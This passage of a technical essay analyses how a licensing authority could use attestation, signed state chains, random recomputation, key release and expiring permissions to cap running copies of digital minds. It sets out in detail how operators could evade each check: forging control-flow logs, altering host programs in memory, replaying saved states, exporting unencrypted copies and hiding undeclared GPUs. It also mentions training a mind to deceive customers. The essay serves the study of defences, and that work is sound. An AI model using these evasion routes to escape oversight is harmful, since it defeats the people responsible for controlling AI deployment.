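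Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured what this protection costs on a server with eight B200 GPUs. They ran the same work on the same machine with confidential computing on and off:

| Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Running a language model, well-configured software | About 1–3% |
| Running a language model, standard software | 30–40% |
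| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Most of the middle figure is avoidable. In confidential mode, standard software has to wait for each new token to return from the GPU before it can continue, and a software patch removes nearly all of that delay. The training figure is harder to reduce because it comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. The slowdown for a mind that learns all the time might be closer to that of training than to that of running a finished model. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, assumed the hardware was secure and tested only its speed.

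### A mind that learns

A language model's weights normally stay fixed once the model is in use, so one digest can identify them for months. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a design that relies on this to produce a signed record of which model and scoring rules assessed each grant application. Bicakci suggests using reviewers' disagreements with the model to check its quality, but not to train it further, because training would undermine the attestation.

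A licensed mind can't easily be kept from learning, and learning changes its saved state. By evening, that state has a digest that nobody could have calculated in the morning, so the authority has no reference value for it.

The host program can instead record where each state came from. Let Sₜ be the mind's state after step t, and xₜ the input it received during that step. A step might be a second or a day. At the end of each one, the host program signs

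rₜ = Sign(t, H(Sₜ₋₁), H(xₜ), H(Sₜ))

Each record names the previous state, the input and the new state, so the records form a chain. Suppose that the licensed mind file has the digest 512 and the host program signs one record a day:

| Day | Previous state | Input | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 512 | 230 | 87 |
| Tuesday | 87 | 415 | 640 |
| Wednesday | 640 | 118 | 309 |

On Thursday morning, the loader accepts only a file whose digest is 309. If the operator edits the saved mind overnight, the file's digest might become 771. No record leads to 771, so the loader rejects the file. The authority can check the whole history without access to the mind's memories, using the seven different digests in the table, the signatures and the quotes that attest to the signing keys.

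Hashing all of a very large mind at every step would take too long, but a tree of hashes can reduce the work. A terabyte contains about 244 million pages of 4,096 bytes. If each hash in the tree covers two hashes below it, the tree has 28 levels above the pages, and a change to one page requires recomputing only that page's hash and 28 others. The saving disappears if most pages change between records.

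If the host program and hardware are sound, the chain establishes that Wednesday's state came from the licensed file, through the approved program, in response to the recorded inputs. It doesn't establish that the new state is acceptable. An operator could spend a month teaching a licensed tutor to deceive customers, or wear it down until it no longer objected to anything, and every record would still be valid. The authority could have an auditing program examine the latest state every few months, as in *Attestable Audit*, but each certificate would cover only the state the program had examined.

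Proof of descent also doesn't rule out other lines of descendants. The operator could save Monday's state, 87, and start it on two machines with different inputs. Each machine would produce a valid chain back to 512, with no record of the other chain.

### Christiano's signed states and inputs

*Secure homes for digital people*, a 2021 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, proposes a similar chain for a different purpose. Christiano wants to protect a digital person from whoever owns the hardware. The person's code runs inside a controller that holds a secret key, and at each step the controller does the following:

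1. It checks that the stored state carries its own signature, and refuses to continue if it doesn't.
2. It decrypts the state and runs the person for one step on the new input.
3. It encrypts and signs the new state, then releases it together with the person's output.

An edited state has no valid signature, so an operator can't edit the person's memories. The host program's chain gives the same protection, but it relies on the chip to keep the signing key secret. Christiano's controller doesn't need a trusted chip for this, because it hides the key with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that scrambles a program so that it still works but its owner can't extract its secrets.

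Christiano estimates that obfuscation slows a program by a factor closer to 10 billion than to 10. Obfuscating only a small controller that checks a much larger computation might eventually reduce the slowdown to a factor of 2, though he finds 10 or 10,000 just as plausible.

Signing states also doesn't stop the operator from copying the person or returning them to an earlier state. The operator could ask the same saved state a question a billion times, in different words, until one version got the desired answer. To prevent this, Christiano adds a small piece of tamper-resistant hardware with a counter. The hardware signs each input together with the counter's value and then increases the counter. The controller accepts an input only if the signed value matches the person's current step.

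Suppose a person at step 41 receives the message "Good morning". The hardware signs the message with 41 and moves on to 42. If the operator restores the state from step 41 and tries a different message, the hardware can only sign that message with 42, and the controller rejects it. Running a second copy requires a second piece of hardware, whose public key the person has to approve.

The counter doesn't prevent exact repetition. The operator still has the message that the hardware signed with counter value 41 and can give it to the restored state any number of times. The person would think and say the same things each time, so the operator would gain no new work. But if Bostrom and Shulman are right that two runs of a program contain twice the experience of one, a cruel operator could multiply the person's suffering by replaying a bad day.

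Christiano also describes a version with simpler devices, each of which holds two secrets and will reveal only one. Each step uses 100 devices. The controller hashes the input and the serial numbers of the next step's devices into a 100-bit string, and each bit determines which secret the operator must obtain from one device. Repeating the step with a different input would give a different string, so the operator would need the second secret from at least one device.

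A trusted outside party, such as a licensing authority, could instead sign the inputs, using an ordinary server in its own building. Every new input would have to make a round trip to the authority, which would be a nuisance for a mind in conversation but tolerable for one that receives its work in daily batches. The mind would also stop whenever the authority's server did.

### Redoing a random sample of steps

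The signed chain provides no assurance if the operator has extracted the signing key. The authority can rely less on the operator's hardware by recomputing part of the record. It picks a step at random and asks for the input and the preceding state. It confirms that both match the digests in the record, runs the step on its own machine, and compares the result with the recorded new state.

Suppose that the operator has altered 500 steps and the authority redoes a random 1% of them all. Each altered step has a 99% chance of escaping, so the probability of catching at least one is

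1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

If the operator alters a single step, the probability of detecting it is only 1%. This is a serious weakness because one step is enough to make a lasting change to the mind. Every later step would be computed correctly from the altered state, so redoing those steps would not reveal the change.

Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, apply random checks to a model during training, when it is similar to a mind that learns. They consider a company that has promised to add noise during training to protect people's data, but might cheat because the noise makes the model worse. A protected virtual machine on the main processor keeps the model's state and adds the noise. Ordinary GPUs, which the company could tamper with, calculate how the model should change at each step. The protected machine draws a secret random number to decide whether to redo a step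 only after the GPU has submitted its answer, so the company can't limit its cheating to steps that won't be checked.

Checking each step with a 10% probability would catch at least one of 40 forged answers about 98.5% of the time, before allowing for rounding errors. The scheme added between 4.4% and 14.9% to the training time of language models. Training entirely on the protected processor would have been eight to nine times slower.

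Ge and colleagues accept that they will miss occasional cheating, and argue that it gains the company little. In their experiments, 50 forged steps improved the model by less than one percentage point on five of six tasks and by about 2.3 points on the other. The gains are small partly because the protected machine caps the size of the GPU's answer at every step. A licensing authority might similarly have the host program reject any step that changes a mind too much. But it is hard to define "too much" for a mind, because even a small edit might remove a scruple.

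There is a moral cost as well, since redoing 1% of a mind's steps means running 1% of its life again.

### Honest machines that disagree

Comparing digests works only if an honest rerun gives exactly the same bits. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. GPUs split long sums into pieces, and the split can depend on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests in the same batch.

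These differences can change what a language model writes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, even though it always chose its most likely next token. Researchers have responded by tolerating, removing or predicting the differences.

Karvonen and colleagues check which model produced a text with a method that tolerates some mismatches. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the provider and the verifier first agree on the seed for the random numbers. The verifier then runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and works out which token it would have chosen at each position. More than 98% of the tokens match when the provider is honest. When they don't match, the verifier measures how far the provider's token fell short of its own choice and averages this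 over many tokens. After 300 tokens, the method could distinguish almost perfectly between the proper model and one whose weights the provider had rounded to 4 bits to save money. A completely different model should be even easier to detect.

They also test a quicker method, which compares compressed records of the model's internal activity and needs only two tokens to detect the rounding. It shows only that the text and the activity are consistent with each other, so a provider could pass the check by writing any text and then running the model over it.

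Other researchers remove the differences. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that software which fixes the order of additions on one type of GPU slows matrix multiplication by about 20%. It presents ReproFuse, a system that produces identical bits on different types of GPU. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a verification service in which independent machines rerun a model's answers. The service needs bit-identical results to settle disputes.

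In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) finds that most of the apparent randomness in AI inference is predictable. Two widely used inference programs gave identical results every time if the type of GPU, the software, the number format, the batch size and the division of work between GPUs stayed the same. The exceptions were a few routines in which parts of the chip add to the same total in no fixed order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor, so a verifier doesn't need to own the same hardware. Most of the information the verifier needs is fixed in advance, and the operator only has to record the batch size at each step.

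In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), however, 4 of 20 repeated runs on a GPU differed from the first run, even though the model and input were the same. An authority that wanted exact comparisons would have to account for this variation when choosing the host program's numerical routines.

Exact comparison can also reveal undisclosed minds running in the same batch. Suppose a GPU processes twenty licensed minds as one batch and the operator secretly adds a twenty-first. The larger batch may change the rounding in the other twenty, in which case a rerun with the reported batch size of 20 would not match. This check isn't dependable, because Cankaya found that neighbouring batch sizes sometimes give identical results. With prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size made no difference while the model was processing the prompt.

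All of these reruns require the verifier to have the model. A cryptographic proof lets the verifier check that the calculation was done correctly without having it. *Seal, Then Sample* produces such a proof for Llama-2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, by dividing the calculation into 163 chunks and proving a sample of five. The verifier checked the proof in 46 seconds on an ordinary processor. Producing the proof for a single use of the model took 13.9 hours, nearly all of it spent recording the calculation in a form suitable for proof. If the system picks the chunks evenly at random, an operator who altered just one would escape detection about 97% of the time. The method is far too slow for a mind that has to keep up with a conversation, but an authority might use it to check occasionally on a mind whose file it doesn't hold.

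Recomputation and proofs both start from work that the operator has reported, so neither can reveal a saved mind running on an undeclared server.

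## Applying the checks to a limit on running copies

Suppose the authority licenses three copies of one mind, to run on an operator's machines A, B and C. Each machine runs a confidential virtual machine with an attested GPU, and its host program may run one mind at a time. The authority collects five kinds of evidence from each machine:

- a launch measurement that covers the host program
- a load log
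- a repeated memory check of the host program's code, at random moments
- control-flow evidence, in the form of a full log that the authority checks with a graph and a shadow stack
- a mind-file digest from the loader.

The table shows which violations each kind of evidence would reveal on its own, assuming the hardware is sound and the evidence arrives. "Sometimes" means the answer depends on the design or timing.

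| Violation | Launch measurement | Load log | Repeated memory check | Control-flow evidence | Mind-file digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong host program | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Unapproved library | No | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Host program altered in memory | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Hijack through data | No | No | No | Sometimes | No |
| Different mind file of the same shape | No | No | No | No | Yes |
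| Second mind run inside the first one's environment | No | No | No | No | No |
| Copy on hardware that is never attested | No | No | No | No | No |

### Cells that depend on the design

The launch measurement catches a wrong host program, but it can miss incorrect settings in the right one. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, calls gaps in measurement perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail. (TEEs, or trusted execution environments, include enclaves and confidential virtual machines.) Trail of Bits heavily emphasized such gaps in its audit of WhatsApp's system. The unmeasured inputs can include environment variables and command-line arguments. If an unmeasured variable set the number of minds per machine, the operator could change it from one to two and still pass the check.

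A memory check catches a wrong host program if it compares the code with an approved reference value, but not if it uses a baseline the machine recorded at loading, because the wrong program would then be the baseline. Control-flow evidence is unreliable here because the recording instructions are usually part of the program, so a substitute program could fabricate a record of a legal path.

An unapproved library loaded after launch doesn't change the launch measurement. On a sealed machine, the kernel would prevent the library from loading. The memory check detects the library only if the check covers all executable memory. Control-flow evidence reveals the library if the host program calls it, because the control-flow graph has no edge for that call, but not if the library runs in a separate process that nobody records.

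The repeated check catches an operator's change to the host program in memory only if the change is still there when the check runs. A trap that permanently marks a register would change this cell to "Yes". Control-flow evidence may show a skipped licence check, but it would show nothing unusual if the operator had changed the limit inside the check from one to two, because the program would then follow its normal path for an accepted request.

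An attack that hijacks a program by changing only its data leaves the code intact, so the memory check passes. Control-flow evidence detects an overwritten return address but not an overwritten count of running minds. The mind-file digest doesn't help either, because the extra mind may come from the licensed file and match its digest.

The load log gets a "No" for a different mind file of the same shape because the file is data. The authority could require the log to include the file, but that entry would itself be a mind-file digest. The "Yes" for the digest assumes that the loader hashes the same bytes it runs.

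If a second mind runs inside the environment of the first, licensed mind, the digest still correctly identifies the outer mind. The inner mind's file must have entered somehow, probably as input. A chain of signed states would include a digest of that input, so an authority that demanded to see every input could find the file, but it would also read everything anyone had ever told the licensed mind.

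A copy on a fourth, undeclared machine leaves no trace in any column, since all the evidence from A, B and C remains true.

### Releasing a key only after a valid quote

Evidence only informs the authority. It gives the authority some control if the operator needs a secret that only a valid quote will release.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to do this for AI models. Pattern Labs is a security company, and Anthropic develops AI models. Their design keeps a model's weights encrypted in storage, while a separate key service holds the decryption key. The enclave gets the key in four steps:

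1. It opens a secure connection to the key service, using ordinary programs on the host to carry the messages.
2. It creates a temporary pair of keys and sends a signed attestation document that contains the public one.
3. The key service checks the document, encrypts the decryption key with that public key, and sends back the result.
4. The enclave recovers the decryption key with its private key and decrypts the weights.

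The host carries the reply but can't read it. A relay attack is also much less useful, because a machine that forwards another machine's quote gets back a key it can't decrypt, unless the private key has leaked.

The program in the enclave is a generic loader, so its hash doesn't identify the model. The authority could still control which mind runs by encrypting the mind file three times, with a different key for each licence. It would approve only a host program that accepts a file if the authority signed it or if an unbroken chain of signed states links it to a file the authority signed. The operator then couldn't substitute another mind on A, B or C, and the authority could withdraw one licence without stopping the other two copies.

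The authority should run the key service itself. If the service belongs to a cloud provider, the provider may be able to bypass the service's rules, and an attacker who takes over an administrator's account can gain access by editing the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also discuss putting the key service inside the enclave, which security researchers at RAND effectively require for the most dangerous models. This placement protects a secret well, but a licensing authority needs to be able to withhold the key later.

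The authority also has to remove each retired version of the host program from the release policy. Otherwise, an operator could restart an old version that has a known bug and use the bug to extract the key.

The arrangement also assumes that nobody has an unencrypted copy of the mind file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a model usually exists unencrypted before its owner prepares it for the enclave, and they recommend destroying that copy or training the model in protected memory from the start. If the operator created the mind on its own computers, the authority would have to take the operator's word that it had kept no unencrypted copy.

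### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for this kind of key release. A manifest identifies a set of model weights and lists the measurements of the software that may unlock them. The model's builder and the key's custodian both sign it. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE told Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, that the format "protects the model from the customer", which is the kind of protection a licensing authority also needs.

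In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique describes a public demonstration of a program that decides whether to release a key. Given two requests, the program released the key to software with an approved measurement and refused it to software with a changed one. But the demonstration used synthetic attestation evidence, a placeholder key, and no protected hardware. The 91 accompanying tests passed, but they use synthetic certificates and don't check a GPU's signatures.

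The demonstration therefore supports the release logic but gives little evidence about whether a real machine would keep the key secret. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. Even there, as Pogorelec points out, a verifier can't tell from a valid signature whether it came from a genuine chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's key.

### Permissions that expire

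Releasing a key after a valid quote is also a check made before use. Machine A might send a valid quote at nine o'clock, receive the key, and be hijacked a minute later. The key would still be in memory, and the authority would no longer control how it was used.

The Weight Custody Manifest addresses this with renewable permission. A machine that does not renew within a set period must stop serving the model and erase the key. The period limits how long a violation can continue after the last good check.

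For a fast mind, even a short period can be long. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, which gives

subjective time = speed relative to a human × clock time

At 1,000 times human speed, a 10-minute renewal interval allows 10,000 subjective minutes, or about 167 hours. An operator who started an extra mind just after a renewal could get about four 40-hour working weeks from it before the next check. Other intervals give these results:

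| Renewal interval | Subjective time between checks | Renewals a day for three copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 259,200 |
| 1 minute | 17 hours | 4,320 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 432 |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 3 |

These limits apply only to violations that the renewal evidence would reveal. If the authority asked only for a new quote with the launch measurement, it would keep renewing permission for an altered host program indefinitely. Each renewal should therefore include the current load log, any register that a memory trap has marked, and the latest link in the chain of mind states.

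The machine also has to enforce the deadline. Siddique warns that developers must connect the expiry rule to the program that serves the model and find a suitable source of time. Siddique also warns that a status change in Python doesn't prove the key is gone from memory. A hijacked host program might ignore the deadline, so a protected monitor would be a better place to enforce it.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses a version that the chip would enforce. A licence would permit a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip would shut down or slow down until it received a new licence. The issuer's signature would prevent forgery, and a device number would tie the licence to one chip. A serial number that increases with each new licence would let the chip reject old ones.

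Measuring work instead of time would suit digital minds well. If a licence covers 167 subjective hours of computation, a mind running at 1,000 times human speed uses it up in about 10 minutes and one running at 2,000 times in about 5, so the operator gets no extra computation by speeding the mind up.

An operator could also export a whole mind between renewals, since copying a terabyte takes 500 seconds and renewals are 10 minutes apart. If the exported copy is unencrypted, it will never need a key again.

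Renewal helps the authority count running copies. Its key service can refuse a fourth request while three permissions are active. If machine A appears to have failed and the operator wants to move its copy to machine D, the authority should wait for A's permission to expire first, because A may still be running.

### What the checks cost

False alarms become more common as renewals become more frequent. If an honest renewal fails once in 100,000 attempts, the three copies would have one false stop about every 231 days with 10-minute renewals, and about 2.6 a day with one-second renewals. Running more copies also increases the number of false alarms, as O'Gara and colleagues warn about clusters of thousands of chips. With 10,000 licensed minds and 10-minute renewals, there would be about 14 false stops a day.

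A machine could avoid many of these stops by requesting renewal 5 minutes into a 10-minute permission, which leaves time to try again. Allowing it to miss a renewal instead would double the exposure, to 333 subjective hours.

A paused mind presumably feels nothing, but any colleagues running at the same speed would be without it for a subjective week during a 10-minute stop. Erasing the key without saving the mind's state would be worse, because if the last save was 10 minutes earlier, the mind would lose a week of memories. The host program should therefore save an encrypted copy of the current state before erasing the key.

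The checks can also slow a mind down. If a mind had to pause for 500 seconds while a terabyte of its state was hashed, other minds running at 1,000 times real time would experience the pause as about 139 hours. A renewal request is much less disruptive because the mind can keep running while the machine waits for a reply.

The authority learns from renewals when each mind runs and on which machine. It learns much more from path logs and inputs. Gloria Z suggests limiting the loss of privacy by checking how software handles data instead of reading the data. For example, an auditor could confirm, without seeing any requests, that every request passes through an approved safety filter. A licensing authority could similarly inspect the host program's rules without reading the minds' conversations.

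That wouldn't remove the concern about power. A service that can stop every licensed mind within 10 minutes would attract attackers, and a bad government could abuse it. O'Gara and colleagues cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a back door for government access to voice messages. Worries about privacy and leaks helped prevent its wide adoption.

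Every added check also enlarges the trusted computing base. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which covers models that unlock after attestation, excludes threats such as vulnerable software inside the virtual machine, a compromised key-release administrator and physical attack. The operator can still switch off the machine or block its network connection, so an expiring permission gives the operator another way to stop a mind.

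The host could attack the software that requests a key, since it passes messages between the enclave and the key service and can send that software malformed ones. An authority that ran all five checks at once might add more bugs than it caught. The mind-file digest needs little extra code, far less than a full path recorder.

### Hardware that nobody declared

The undeclared copy could be on an attested machine rather than in a secret building. As Gloria Z points out, the machine's operator can start a second confidential virtual machine beside the first, and neither can inspect the other. The authority could receive perfect reports from the first while the second runs whatever the operator likes.

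Small gaps matter in a large data centre. Gloria Z considers one with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the operator hid 1% of that capacity, it could secretly perform 10¹⁷ operations a second. In about 100 days, it would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in an AI treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). If a mind needed eight GPUs, the same 1% could run twelve unlicensed copies.

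Key release is useful here because an undeclared machine can't open the encrypted mind file. It gives no protection against a copy that the operator kept from before encryption or exported later. To find such copies, the authority would have to account for the hardware itself. It could compare a data centre's power use and network traffic with the declared work. It could also send a GPU a calculation that needs the licensed mind's data and demand a quick answer, which the GPU couldn't give if another mind had replaced that data in memory. Both methods require the authority to know where the hardware is.

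Chips that need a licence to work would also cover undeclared sites, but manufacturers are still making large numbers of chips that don't need one. O'Gara and colleagues therefore favour methods that can work on existing chips, and warn that a new chip design could take several years to reach production.

### Whether to rely on trusted hardware

The case for trusted hardware begins with how hard chips are to copy. O'Gara and colleagues argue that data and algorithms can spread easily, whereas advanced chips are physical objects that come from a few companies. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules could target them while affecting almost no one else. Reliable evidence of compliance might also reassure rivals who would otherwise break a rule for fear that others already had.

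Gloria Z, who wrote the post during a MIRI fellowship but doesn't speak for the institute, also argues that companies have a commercial reason to solve many of the same problems without waiting for a regulator. Apple, WhatsApp and Google already use attested machines to offer private AI services. Cryptographic proofs, the main alternative, are still far too slow.

The case against relying on chip security for licensing is that most of it protects users from outsiders, whereas a licensing system has to withstand the user. O'Gara and colleagues say that existing components need rigorous new testing before anyone uses them for this purpose. Gloria Z considers most of the known security flaws fixable but finds the dependence on chipmakers harder to accept, since anyone who can certify a signing key can produce a valid report without owning the chip. Gloria Z also sees no settled way to prove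 that an operator has declared all its computing power.

How much these objections matter depends on the operator. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish adversaries who will spend heavily but want to avoid discovery from those who don't care about being discovered. A company with three valuable licences to lose probably wants to avoid discovery, so attestation combined with surprise inspections could deter it. A government that wanted a thousand copies for its own use might not care, and could easily keep inspectors out.

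Chips that lack these mechanisms may become less of a problem over time. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip lasts about three years, so most of the old stock would be gone within several years of a switch to licensed designs. But an operator with a hidden copy would have good reason to keep a few old chips running longer.
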